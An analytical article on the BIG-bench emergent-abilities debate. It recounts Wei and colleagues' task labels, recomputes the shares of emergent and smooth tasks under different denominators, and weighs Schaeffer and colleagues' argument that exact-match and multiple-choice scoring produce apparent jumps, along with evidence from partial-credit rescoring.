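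### What the keywords show

The people who submitted tasks to BIG-bench tagged them with keywords such as "common sense" or "multilingual", and one task can have several. For every keyword with at least five tasks, Wei and colleagues calculated the share of its tasks that they had labelled emergent. They compared shares rather than counts because the keywords with the most emergent tasks were also the most common keywords.

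Wei and colleagues found no clear trend in which types of task are emergent. The five types with the highest shares of emergent tasks were analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation (deciding which meaning of a word a sentence uses), truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. Logical and causal reasoning did not have especially high shares. Arithmetic and mathematics had relatively low ones, which Wei and colleagues had not expected because some of the earliest examples of emergence came from arithmetic.

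This counts against the idea that reasoning tasks in general improve abruptly, but the figures are sensitive to small changes because most keywords had fewer than 20 tasks. For a keyword with ten tasks, changing one label moves the share by ten percentage points.

The low figure for arithmetic also depends on which tasks were counted and how. The count leaves out the plain arithmetic task, which emerged at 1 billion parameters, because Wei and colleagues had no category for it. It also includes the five versions of simple arithmetic as separate smooth tasks. These versions probably all carry the arithmetic keyword. If so, counting them as one task and adding plain arithmetic to the emergent tasks would raise arithmetic's share. It is impossible to tell whether the share would then be high without the tags for every task.

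The "multi-step" keyword comes closest to testing the explanation directly, but it had one of the larger shares of flat tasks. So did computer code and context length, the keyword for tasks with long inputs. Visual reasoning had the largest share, with 8 of its 13 tasks flat. Many multi-step tasks were thus still at chance for every model in the study, so they can't show whether improvement would be gradual or abrupt. Some of them, including tracking shuffled objects and web of lies, later became part of BIG-Bench Hard. Newer models do well on that benchmark, but they differ from the 2022 models in much more than size, so their scores don't show how performance on these tasks changes with size alone.

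## What share of the tasks falls into each class?

Wei and colleagues labelled about a third of 210 BIG-bench tasks as emergent and slightly fewer as smoothly improving. They published the labels as lists without totals, so the counts and percentages below come from adding up the entries.

| Label | Tasks | Share of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothly increasing | 58 | 28% |
| Emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 | 12% |
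| Emergent with PaLM | 42 | 20% |
| Flat | 45 | 21% |
| Above chance, but unrelated to model size | 27 | 13% |
| Worse with model size | 5 | 2% |
| Too few examples, incomplete results or odd curves | 8 | 4% |

The two emergent lists contain 67 tasks, or 32 percent of the total. Even among the 125 tasks that are either smooth or emergent, only 46 percent are smooth. This doesn't match Quanta Magazine's description of most BIG-bench tasks as improving smoothly and predictably.

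The two co-authors who agreed on the emergent labels presumably gave doubtful tasks other labels, so 67 is probably a cautious count by their own standard. Because they worked together, there is no figure for how often two people reading the curves separately would agree. Wei and colleagues needed the labels only for their chart of keywords, but other researchers have since relied on them more heavily. Schaeffer and colleagues, for example, used them to calculate that two scoring rules account for more than 92 percent of claimed emergent abilities.

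### The tasks that fit no class

On 27 tasks, including Boolean expressions and a spelling-bee game, models beat chance but larger ones did no better than smaller ones. On five tasks, larger models did worse. Four of the five test for social bias, and the other asks for film recommendations.

BBQ Lite, one of the bias tests, has two versions. The one stored as a plain data file is classed as "smoothly increasing", while results on the other get worse with scale, probably because the two measure different things. A model can answer more questions correctly while its remaining mistakes become more stereotyped, and Wei and colleagues note that bias on BBQ can grow with scale when the context is ambiguous.

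The last eight tasks have no usable label. Three had too few examples, three had incomplete results, and one text-generation task had negative scores that Wei and colleagues couldn't explain. The eighth is plain arithmetic, which emerged at 1 billion parameters. In the caption of their keyword chart, Wei and colleagues define the early emergent class as tasks that stayed near chance until LaMDA's 137-billion-parameter model or GPT-3's 175-billion-parameter model. Plain arithmetic doesn't fit that definition, but neither does modified arithmetic, which is in the class even though GPT-3 could already do it at 13 billion parameters. Counting plain arithmetic as emergent too would raise the emergent count to 68.

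### Which model succeeded first

Wei's blog post *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists the first model to succeed on each of the 67 tasks. It gives PaLM's middle size as 64 billion parameters, while the paper gives 62 billion.

| First model above chance | Place in its family | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 13 billion | Second largest | 2 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | Largest | 15 |
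| LaMDA, 137 billion | Largest | 8 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | Smallest | 3 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | Middle | 14 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | Largest | 25 |

For 48 of the 67 tasks, or 72 percent, the first model to succeed was the largest in its family. The evidence for a jump is then a single point at the end of the curve, and there is no larger model to show whether the score kept rising, levelled off or fell. The count may be a little lower because the sizes in the post look approximate. For example, Wei credits word unscrambling to LaMDA at 137 billion parameters, but the paper gives a size of around 68 billion.

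The three tasks listed under PaLM's smallest model are debugging code, judging whether a question comes with enough information to answer it, and Persian reading comprehension. There was no smaller PaLM model, so the models that failed at these tasks came from other families. They included the largest GPT-3 model, which has about 22 times as many parameters as the smallest PaLM model and used about eight times the training compute. An ability that appears in a small model but not in a much larger one doesn't fit Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence. Without these three tasks, the emergent count is 64. Breakthroughness couldn't detect such a jump, because it compares models within one family.

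Adding one model family, PaLM, raised the share of emergent tasks from 12 to 32 percent. Every earlier model scored at chance on the 42 tasks on PaLM's list, so without PaLM the same method would have classed 25 tasks as emergent (12 percent) and 87 as flat (41 percent).

The emergent share will tend to keep growing in this way. Once small models have scored at chance on a task, a larger model that does well on it makes the task emergent by definition, so the task can hardly become "smoothly increasing". If later models solved all 45 flat tasks, the emergent total would reach 112, or 53 percent of the 210, while the smooth share would stay at 28 percent. Current models do well on the flat tasks that went into BIG-Bench Hard, so an updated list would almost certainly have more emergent tasks than the 2022 list.

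### Choosing the denominator

The shares also depend on which tasks go into the total.

| Tasks included | Total | Emergent | Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 210 | 32% | 28% |
| Tasks with a usable label | 202 | 33% | 29% |
| Smooth, emergent and flat tasks | 170 | 39% | 34% |
| Smooth and emergent tasks | 125 | 54% | 46% |

*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) reproduces a chart based on Wei's data that covers 202 tasks, those left after removing the eight without a usable label. The keyword chart covers 170 tasks and classes flat tasks as non-emergent. This is questionable because Wei and colleagues describe flat tasks as candidates for future emergence.

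Which share to use depends on the question. The 125 tasks that improved are the right base for working out how often an improvement was abrupt. For estimating the chance that a new task of the same kind would be emergent with the models of 2022, the full 210 is better. Figures such as "more than half" or "about a third" are ambiguous unless the total is given.

The shares also depend on what counts as one task. Counting the five versions of simple arithmetic as one would cut the smooth tasks from 58 to 54 and raise the emergent share of improving tasks from 54 to 55 percent. This change is small, but the shares could shift much more in a benchmark with many near-duplicate tasks.

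The choice of benchmark has a larger effect on the share. Wei's post lists 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects (89 percent) as emergent, compared with 32 percent of BIG-bench tasks. For 44 of those subjects, the first model to succeed was the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, and the next smaller Chinchilla model has 7 billion parameters. This tenfold gap may account for part of the high share. BIG-bench, meanwhile, contains whatever tasks its contributors submitted. Neither percentage is therefore an estimate for language tasks in general.

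### Where labels conflict

Schaeffer and colleagues label the periodic-table task a "published emergent ability" in a figure and credit the BIG-bench paper. Since the task is on the smooth list, they probably use "emergent" for tasks with high breakthroughness too.

Wei and colleagues classify TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, in two ways in the same paper. In the main text, they call it emergent because the largest Gopher model scored more than 20 percent above chance after the smaller ones had failed. In their lists of BIG-bench tasks, they put it among those on which models beat chance but scores show no relation to model size. The Gopher result used a multiple-choice version, so the two labels may describe different questions as well as different models.

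Without a threshold for "near chance", tasks with similar scores can be put in different classes. Two such tasks appear in *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022), which tests U-PaLM, a version of PaLM with a little extra training, on 21 hard BIG-bench tasks. Most were meant to be tasks on which PaLM stayed roughly flat at 8 and 62 billion parameters and then improved at 540 billion, but the selection also allowed tasks that were still near chance at 540 billion. The largest PaLM model scored 54.2 percent on hyperbaton (choosing which of two sentences has its adjectives in the natural order) and 55.3 percent on navigate (deciding whether a list of steps leads back to the starting point). Guessing gets 50 percent on both. Yet Wei and colleagues list hyperbaton as emergent with PaLM and navigate as flat.

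The labels may be based on results with different prompts, so these scores don't prove that either label was a mistake. But they do show that a small difference can separate the two classes. Requiring ten points above chance would make both tasks flat on these scores, and requiring three would make both emergent.

Labels based on breakthroughness don't match the hand-made ones either. Of the six tasks that *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* classes as breakthroughs on OPT, Wei and colleagues list three as emergent (line-of-code descriptions, phrase relatedness and Swahili proverbs) and two as smooth (human organs and senses, and implied answers). They set aside the sixth, questions about the Tao, because it has too few examples. The two classifications used different model families and different rules, and either could explain the disagreement.

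### Smooth averages

An average over many tasks can improve steadily even if few of the tasks do. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, report that PaLM's average over 58 BIG-bench tasks rose log-linearly, meaning that multiplying the model's size by a given factor added about the same number of points each time. This is a different set from the 58 tasks on the smooth list. PaLM also came in only three sizes, and three results can fairly easily fall on a straight line.

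*Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 forum post, compares each task's gain between PaLM's 8- and 62-billion-parameter models with its gain between the 62- and 540-billion-parameter models. The first gains explained only 4 percent of the variation in the second. The two increases in model size are almost equal on a logarithmic axis, so if every task had followed its own straight line, its second gain would have been about 1.06 times its first, and the first gains would have predicted the second almost perfectly.

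Commenters objected that the scores were noisy and that gains measured in percentage points look artificially small near 0 and 100. The post's author replied that noise alone would produce a negative correlation between the two gains. A lucky score at 62 billion parameters makes the first gain too large and the second too small, and if the scores were pure noise, the correlation would be −0.5. One commenter pointed out that a correlation near zero therefore suggests some real consistency within tasks, roughly cancelled out by noise. That seems right, and it means the 4 percent can't be turned into a count of abrupt tasks. The result is still a good reason not to assume that individual tasks improved steadily because their average did.

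### Smooth is not the same as linear

Wei and colleagues call a task "smoothly increasing" if performance on it rose predictably with model size, even if it rose in unequal steps. High linearity, as measured by the BIG-bench statistic L, requires nearly equal steps. The 28 percent figure is therefore not the share of tasks with high linearity, which can't be calculated from the lists.

A curve can also be smooth in the mathematical sense and still look like a jump. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, derive a formula for the probability that a model with N parameters gives a correct answer:

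P = exp(−c × N^(−α))

Here c and α are positive constants that depend on the task. The derivation starts from the finding that a model's loss, its error in predicting text, falls as a power of model size. It assumes that the loss on every token of the answer falls this way, at the same rate, and that a large enough model could get each token right. Multiplying the token probabilities then gives the formula.

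Take c = 3 and α = 0.5, with N in billions. These values are invented, but they show the shape:

| Parameters | Probability of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 10 million | Less than one in a trillion |
| 100 million | 0.008% |
| 1 billion | 5% |
| 10 billion | 39% |
| 100 billion | 74% |

The formula has no break, but on a test with a few hundred questions, the two smallest models would almost certainly score zero, so someone sorting curves by hand could reasonably call the task emergent.

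Hu and colleagues found something similar on emoji movie, where the model has to name a film from a row of emojis. Wei and colleagues list this task as emergent with PaLM. Hu and colleagues trained their own models, with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and sampled answers to each question until one was right or they reached a limit. This let them measure success rates as low as about one in 100,000, and the rates rose predictably with model size. They had changed the task somewhat, removing films whose titles are common words and having the models write out their reasoning. Even so, the task can be both emergent and smooth, because "emergent" describes how the scores look at the resolution of an ordinary test, while "smooth" can also describe the underlying probabilities.

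On some tasks, performance rose smoothly but at an increasing rate that the formula couldn't fit. Hu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence. Such tasks don't clearly fit a two-way split into smooth and emergent.

### Counts on other collections of tasks

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, made a more recent count. They went back to results from Gadre and colleagues (2024), who had trained models on several collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks, some of them from BIG-bench. Their horizontal axis is not model size but validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text held back from training. In the best case, they write, scores follow a curve of this form:

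y = a × exp(c × x) + b

Here y is the task score, x is the validation measure, and a, b and c are constants. Lourie and colleagues call a task linear in the sense that plotting y against exp(c × x) gives a straight line. The term doesn't refer to equal steps between model sizes.

Eighteen of the 46 tasks, or 39 percent, came close to a straight line after a transformation of this kind. Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 into five classes: inverse (worse with scale), nonmonotonic (changing direction), noisy, trendless and breakthrough. They call a task a breakthrough if its scores fit an S-shaped curve better than a straight line. Since an S-shaped curve can rise steadily, a task they class as a breakthrough could be smoothly increasing under Wei and colleagues' classification.

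This 39 percent, from Lourie and colleagues, is the share of tasks that are predictable, whereas the 39 percent in the table of denominators, from the BIG-bench lists, is the share that are emergent. The 61 percent of tasks that failed the linear test do not all count as abrupt, because some have noisy, falling or trendless scores.

The figure of 39 percent is also less precise than it looks. If the 46 tasks were a random sample from some larger set, the 95 percent range would run from about 25 to 53 percent, and they are not a random sample. The classes themselves changed between experiments. Ten of the tasks also appear in results from Magnusson and colleagues (2025), and three of the ten showed a different trend there:

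- CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in the first set of results and close to linear in the second. The two versions of the test offered different numbers of answer choices.
- BoolQ looked trendless in the second set because the models covered too narrow a range of loss.
- MMLU rose in both, but with a different shape and a different amount of noise.

Software faults can also affect which class a task appears to fall into. Lourie and colleagues left out SIQA, a test of social reasoning, because one version of the testing software listed wrong answers as correct. An answer key with enough errors could make a task on which models were improving look trendless or even inverse.

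*Small-Scale Experiments* (August 2026) still cites this count, describing "as little as 39%" of tasks as scaling reliably. According to the paper, carefully chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but don't remove it.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) classifies single problems instead of whole tasks and finds inverse scaling on 7.7 percent of them. A task can contain many such problems and still improve on average, so this share isn't comparable with the 2 percent of BIG-bench tasks that get worse with scale. The same paper cites the BIG-bench paper for a count of 12 tasks with inverse scaling out of 204, but Wei and colleagues list only five out of 210. Different models or a different rule for "worse" could explain the gap.

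The number of tasks in a class can depend heavily on how many model families must show the same pattern. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compared four families of vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on subtasks from several benchmarks. It found inverse scaling, where a larger model does worse than a smaller one from the same family, in at least two families for 42 subtasks, in at least three for 13, and in all four for only one, a test of reasoning about several views of a scene. For the BIG-bench lists, success by a single model was enough to count a task as emergent. Requiring the same jump in two families would probably have left far fewer than 67 tasks.

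## Why do abrupt cases cluster in exact-match and multiple-choice scoring?

Over 92 percent of the BIG-bench tasks that Wei labelled emergent use exact string match or multiple choice grade, which are both all-or-nothing scoring rules. Schaeffer and colleagues take this as evidence that the scoring rules produce the jumps. But most BIG-bench tasks use one of these rules, so most abrupt tasks would too, whatever caused the jumps.

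### The count across 39 metrics

A jump that reflects a real change in the models should appear under every reasonable metric, while a jump produced by the metric should appear mainly under metrics that respond unevenly to steady improvement. Schaeffer and colleagues tested which of these holds for BIG-bench. They worked from published results because several of the model families were private. They analyzed one scaling curve for each triplet of task, metric and model family, such as modified arithmetic, exact string match and LaMDA.

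"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used the emergence score, another name for breakthroughness, and found possible emergence under at most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics, the ones normally used to report each task's results. A second count, using Wei's hand labels, found emergent tasks under 4 of the 39. The 92 percent figure comes from this second count and probably means 62 of the 67 BIG-bench tasks Wei lists, or 92.5 percent.

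The count based on the emergence score uses a very high cut-off, which Berti and colleagues give as 100. They argue that scores from 20 to 100 could also indicate emergence. They point out that four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent have an emergence score of 8.5, which is below even 20. PaLM can't reach either cut-off because a family with three model sizes can't score above 2, so the count excludes all 42 tasks that first emerged with PaLM.

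The hand labels include PaLM, but Wei's list gives only each task and the first model to succeed on it, without a metric. Schaeffer and colleagues must have added the metrics themselves, presumably by looking up the preferred one for each task. With one metric per task, we can't tell from the count whether a task that jumps under exact match would also jump under another rule, and the argument depends on this.

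"4 of 39" also sounds more selective than it is. Eight of the 39 metrics have names that refer to bias, stereotypes or fairness, and others, such as "targets_reached", seem specific to a single task. Four more, "accuracy", "avg_acc", "mean_accuracy" and "pair-wise-accuracy", probably work in much the same way.

### How common the two rules are

Whether 92 percent is high depends on what share of the other tasks use the same two rules. Schaeffer and colleagues don't report this base rate. The table shows what different base rates would imply, assuming 62 of the 67 emergent tasks use the two rules and there are 210 tasks in all.

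| Share of all tasks using the two rules | Emergent among those tasks | Emergent among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 5% |
| 70% | 42% | 8% |
| 80% | 37% | 12% |
| 90% | 33% | 24% |
| 93% | 32% | 33% |

If half of all tasks were scored by exact match or multiple choice, those tasks would be about twelve times as likely to be emergent as the rest. If 93 percent were scored that way, there would be no clustering.

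The nearest published figure to the base rate of these two metrics comes from Ye and colleagues, who kept only the BIG-bench records whose preferred metric was exact string match, multiple choice grade or ROUGE-L-Sum. This retained 93 percent of the records they had at that point. The figure only approximates the base rate because it includes a third metric and counts records, so a task with many subtasks weighs more than a task with one. Ye and colleagues had also already removed the programmatic tasks, which run their own code, leaving only those stored as plain data files.

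So the 92 percent figure is almost uninformative for the plain data-file tasks. Even if all the emergent ones used one of the three metrics, their share would be only seven points above the base rate.

Across all 210 tasks, the base rate is probably lower. In the hand-label count, 35 preferred metrics have no emergent tasks. If each of them belongs to a separate task, and five emergent tasks use the other two metrics, at most 170 tasks (81 percent) can use exact string match or multiple choice grade. The true limit may be a little higher, because several of the bias metrics look like parts of one task. If the base rate is about 80 percent, tasks scored with exact string match or multiple choice grade would be roughly three times as likely to be emergent as the rest, a much smaller difference than "over 92 percent" suggests.

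The clustering may not come from the metrics, because tasks with unusual metrics are often unusual in other ways. A test of social bias, for example, has no obvious chance level for scores to jump from. Games such as twenty questions need a program to respond to the model, and Wei and colleagues list twenty questions as flat. To separate the effect of the metric from the effect of the task, researchers have to score the same answers in more than one way.

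The table also shows that all-or-nothing scoring isn't enough to produce a jump. At a base rate of 80 percent, 63 percent of the tasks under the two rules are not emergent. The study of OPT models, which covered only multiple-choice tasks, found 12 linear tasks and 6 breakthrough tasks.

Schaeffer and colleagues also count some metrics that give partial credit as "sharp". One of these, ROUGE-L-Sum, has a high emergence score. It rewards words that appear in the same order in the output and a reference answer, and combines the matches from multiple references. For example, if one reference matches the first and second words of a five-word output and another matches the first, third and fifth, the output gets credit for four words. In simulations, the metric fell sharply when the error rate per token rose from 5 to 10 percent. Counting such metrics as sharp may well be right, but it makes the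 prediction that jumps appear under sharp metrics hard to disprove, since the three sharp metrics that Ye and colleagues kept cover nearly all of their records.

The same caution applies outside BIG-bench. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that 81.3 percent of them used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, and 40.7 percent used it alone. Metrics that give partial credit for near misses appeared in 20.9 percent. Most examples of abrupt improvement in published benchmarks would therefore involve exact matching even if the metric had no effect on abruptness.

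Schaeffer and colleagues became a little more careful between versions of their paper. In the caption to the main figure of the May 2023 preprint, they conclude that researchers' metrics create emergent abilities. In the conference version, they conclude only that metrics can explain them. In both versions, they say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### How exact match turns steady progress into a jump

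The case for the metrics doesn't rest on the count alone. Schaeffer and colleagues also propose a mechanism, which uses the same assumption as the formula from Hu and colleagues: the loss on each token of the answer follows a power law. For a model with N parameters:

loss = (N / c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is a negative one, so the loss shrinks as N grows. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. That probability is therefore:

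p = exp(−loss)

It rises smoothly towards 1. Exact string match requires every token to be right. If the answer has n tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, then:

exact-match score ≈ pⁿ

For an answer of five tokens, the results are:

| Chance of getting each token right | Exact-match score | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
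| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

Suppose a model has probability p of getting each token of a five-token answer right, independently of the others. Raising p from 50 to 70 percent adds 14 points to the exact-match score, and raising it from 70 to 90 percent adds 42. Each increase lowers the average number of wrong tokens by one.

The blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023) compares this to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. The post doesn't conclude that such sharp rises are unreal, since one wrong step can ruin the result of a long chain of reasoning. Wei similarly argues that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and giving credit for 37 doesn't help.

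Schaeffer and colleagues tested how answer length affects accuracy in four GPT-3 family models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as pⁿ predicts.

On a logarithmic size axis, though, longer answers shift the curve to the right without changing its shape. Putting the power law into pⁿ gives exp(−n × (N / c)^α), where increasing n has the same effect as increasing c. If α is −0.5, a model must be 25 times as large to reach the same score on five-token answers as on one-token answers. Over a fixed range of model sizes, a plot may show the flat start of the curve for long answers but only the top of the curve for short ones, which makes improvement on the long answers look more abrupt.

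The steepness of the rise depends on how fast the loss falls as models grow. For a score to rise from 1 to 50 percent, the loss per token has to fall by a factor of 6.6, however long the answer is. If α is −0.5, that takes a 44-fold increase in parameters. The formula can produce such a rise between two neighbouring models only if they differ greatly in size or the loss falls very quickly.

Arithmetic with GPT-3 seems to involve both. Berti and colleagues quote scores of about 1, 8 and 80 percent on three-digit addition for the three largest models (6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters). Fitting the formula to the first two scores predicts 79 percent for the largest model. Because those two scores are rounded, the prediction could be anywhere from about 68 to 88 percent, but the formula clearly predicts a jump like the one observed for such a large increase in model size.

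This is one task and one model family, so it shows only that the mechanism can work. The fit also needs an α of about −0.9, so the loss per token nearly halves every time the model doubles in size, while loss on ordinary text falls far more slowly. The smooth scaling of loss on ordinary text therefore can't explain why these models improved so quickly at addition, even if exact match explains the shape of the curve.

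### Tokens and questions that differ in difficulty

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that two of their assumptions are false, namely that a model gets each token right independently of the others and that its error rate is the same for every token.

If p is the share of tokens that are right, the exact-match score can depend heavily on how errors are spread across answers. With p at 70 percent and five tokens per answer, the score is 17 percent if errors are independent, 70 percent if each answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong, and zero if every answer contains at least one mistake.

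Defining p as the chance of getting a token right when all the earlier tokens are right avoids the independence assumption. If the model samples each token according to its probabilities, multiplying these chances gives the exact probability of getting the whole answer right. Differences in difficulty between tokens and between questions are still a problem, and they can raise or lower the result.

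One hard token in an answer can hold down the exact-match score. If a model has a 95 percent chance of getting each of four tokens right and a 20 percent chance on the fifth, the average is 80 percent. Raising that average to the fifth power gives 33 percent, but the actual chance of a correct answer is 16 percent. The score depends mostly on when models start to get the hard token right, such as a digit that requires carrying.

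Differences between questions have the opposite effect. Suppose p is 90 percent on half of the questions and 50 percent on the other half. The average is 70 percent, for which the formula gives a score of 17 percent, but the true average score is 31 percent. The model starts to answer the easy questions correctly while it still fails the hard ones, so the curve rises earlier and more gradually.

In their appendix, Schaeffer and colleagues ignore this variation by using the average of the logarithm in place of the logarithm of the average, an approximation they acknowledge most mathematicians would object to. The formula therefore suits BIG-bench tasks with uniform questions, such as modified arithmetic, much better than tasks with mixed ones, such as qa_wikidata.

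### Low scores on small tests

Under the formula, small models should have low but nonzero scores, which a short test can record as zero. With 100 questions, the lowest score above zero is 1 percent, so a model with a true success rate of 0.1 percent will usually score zero.

A model can improve considerably while its exact-match score stays at zero. A score of zero on 100 questions is statistically compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 3 percent, which for five-token answers corresponds to getting each token right about half the time. With 1,000 questions, the limit falls to 0.3 percent, which still corresponds to about 31 percent per token.

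Schaeffer and colleagues generated additional arithmetic questions to test this. On the larger test, all four GPT-3 models scored above chance under the original all-or-nothing rule, so the small models had some ability that a smaller test could easily have missed.

Berti and colleagues object that the new plot uses a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes large gains look smaller. On a linear axis, accuracy still rises from under 10 percent to nearly 100 percent at the largest model. The extra questions show that smaller models already had some of the ability, which counts against a strict reading of "not present in smaller models", but the rise is still steep for someone who needs correct answers.

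### What multiple-choice scoring adds

Under multiple choice grade, the model doesn't have to produce a string of correct tokens, so multiplying token probabilities can't explain the jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues instead explain them by the threshold at which the correct option becomes the most probable one.

The simple version of this explanation assumes that a model gives the correct option the same probability on every question. On a two-option task, the score would then be zero while that probability was below one half and jump to 100 percent once it rose above. But real curves start at chance, so a small model must already give the correct option the higher probability on about half of the questions.

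Average accuracy over many questions can rise smoothly from the start, even though each question has a threshold. Suppose the correct option's lead over the wrong one varies from question to question in a bell curve centred on zero, so the model scores 50 percent. If a larger model improves every lead by a tenth of a standard deviation, the score rises to 54 percent. An improvement of half a standard deviation gives 69 percent, and a full one gives 84 percent.

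In this simple picture, a long plateau at chance means that larger models weren't getting noticeably better at telling the right option from the wrong one. They may still have been improving in some other way, since a model can learn what sort of answer fits a question before it learns which answer is correct. For example, the probability of the correct option could rise from 2 to 6 percent while that of the wrong one rises from 3 to 9 percent. The correct option is then three times as likely as before, but the wrong one is still 1.5 times as likely as the correct one.

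In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how closely different scores tracked training compute on each question, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks from outside BIG-bench. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90 percent of questions. That share fell to 40 percent when they considered only the probabilities of the listed options relative to one another. Switching to the Brier score made little further difference, but switching to accuracy reduced the share again.

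Much of the irregularity on that benchmark comes from how models divide probability between right and wrong options, before any all-or-nothing scoring rule applies. Wei and colleagues saw a similar pattern in LaMDA on three emergent BIG-bench tasks. The average log-probabilities of correct and incorrect answers changed together at first, then separated at the scale where accuracy rose substantially. The jump in accuracy on those tasks reflects both the scoring method and a change in what the models could distinguish.

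Larger tests also help less with multiple-choice tasks. When the chance level is near zero, a few correct answers in several thousand attempts are enough to reveal some ability. On a four-option task, it takes about 7,500 questions to distinguish, with reasonable confidence, a score of 26 percent from the 25 percent expected from guessing. Hu and colleagues use repeated sampling to detect very low success rates, but for this reason they leave tasks with a chance level above zero to future research.

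### How many jumps could be luck

With enough curves to choose from, some will look emergent because of noise. How many do depends on the number of triplets. The factors that Schaeffer and colleagues give multiply to 88,000 triplets, not the million they state.

Even 88,000 is probably too high, because it is based on 40 metrics per task. The whole benchmark has only about that many different preferred metrics, and some, such as gender-bias scores, wouldn't apply to most tasks. The filtered records that Ye and colleagues used cover 313 subtasks and six model families, which gives at most 1,878 curves with one metric per subtask, or 9,390 if we count each of the five prompt lengths separately. If one curve in a thousand looked emergent by chance, there would be about two false cases in 1,878 curves, or nine in 9,390.

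The hand labels cover even fewer curves: 630, from 210 tasks and three main model families (GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM). On a test with 100 four-option questions, a model that guesses will score at least ten points above chance about 1.6 percent of the time. If that happened to the largest model in a family, the curve could look emergent. At that rate, luck would produce about ten such curves in 630, and fewer in practice because many tasks have more than 100 questions. Luck could therefore account for some of the 67 emergent tasks, but not most.

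Sampling noise also can't account for the clustering under exact match. A model that guesses on open questions almost never produces the target string, so its score will not jump by chance. False jumps are most likely on multiple-choice tasks with few questions. The logical arguments task, which Wei and colleagues label emergent, may be one such case. It has 32 questions, so a guessing model's score has a standard error of seven to nine percentage points, depending on the number of options.

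## Does the jump disappear when the same tasks are scored with partial credit?

Partial credit removes the jump on some BIG-bench tasks, but on others a jump or at least a bend remains. According to Wei, the BIG-bench paper had already shown that the log-probability of correct answers can improve smoothly on tasks where accuracy jumps. Several groups have since rescored tasks with abrupt jumps, and their results seem to conflict.

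Part of the conflict comes from mixing two questions: whether a model's output probabilities change suddenly with size, and whether its number of correct answers does. Rescoring helps answer only the first question, because it doesn't change the model's answers.

Two more experiments add to those of Schaeffer and Wei. Du, Zeng and colleagues rescored two exam-style tests, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). Wu and Lo ran 56 openly available models on BIG-bench tasks in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024).

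| Source | Tasks and models | Partial-credit score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Four multiple-choice BIG-bench tasks, LaMDA | Brier score | Jumps disappear |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Two arithmetic tasks, GPT-3 | Token edit distance | Jumps disappear |
| Wei and colleagues | Six BIG-bench tasks, LaMDA | Cross-entropy | Early improvement, with a bend on three tasks |
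| Wei and colleagues | Three written-answer BIG-bench tasks | BLEU, ROUGE, BLEURT | Jumps remain |
| Du and colleagues | MMLU and C-Eval, three models during training | Brier score, probability of the correct option | Turning points remain |
| Wu and Lo | Persian question answering and arithmetic, 56 models | Modified Brier score | Persian smooth, arithmetic still jumps |

### Written answers

Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same GPT-3 answers to the arithmetic test by accuracy and by token edit distance. Accuracy jumped when the correct answer had four or five digits, but token edit distance improved steadily from one model to the next. Berti and colleagues dispute how steady the improvement was and point to irregular curves for several answer lengths.

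The choice of models is a bigger limitation. The four available GPT-3 models included none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. GPT-3's published jump on modified arithmetic came at 13 billion, inside that gap, so the experiment couldn't show how token edit distance changes there.

Berti and colleagues also object to token edit distance itself. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 is only one edit away, although it is off by 7,000. If each digit is a token, a model that answers 9999 when the sum is 10000 is five edits away, although it is off by only one. Token edit distance is therefore a poor measure of arithmetic skill. But Schaeffer and colleagues only need to show that the answers change gradually, and a growing share of correct digits is a gradual change.

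Wei and colleagues looked for jumps on three written-answer tasks, using every score that BIG-bench provides for them. The scores included BLEU and ROUGE, which measure word overlap, and BLEURT, a trained model that rates how close two texts are in meaning. The jump appeared under all of these scores, so Wei and colleagues conclude that exact match does not completely explain it.

This result is stronger evidence for some tasks than for others. Berti and colleagues name modified arithmetic, the periodic-table task and phonetic transliteration among the tasks that jump under partial credit, and these are probably the three. The answer to a modified-arithmetic question is a single number. If the target is 425, the answer 424 shares no word with it, so it scores no higher on BLEU or ROUGE than on exact match. Wei and colleagues left out word unscrambling for much the same reason, which seems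 to justify excluding modified arithmetic too, along with any periodic-table question with a one-word answer.

Transliteration is the better test because its answers are whole sentences, so a model can get some words right and others wrong. But BLEU and ROUGE give no credit for a word with one wrong letter, so scoring the output letter by letter would be a fairer check.

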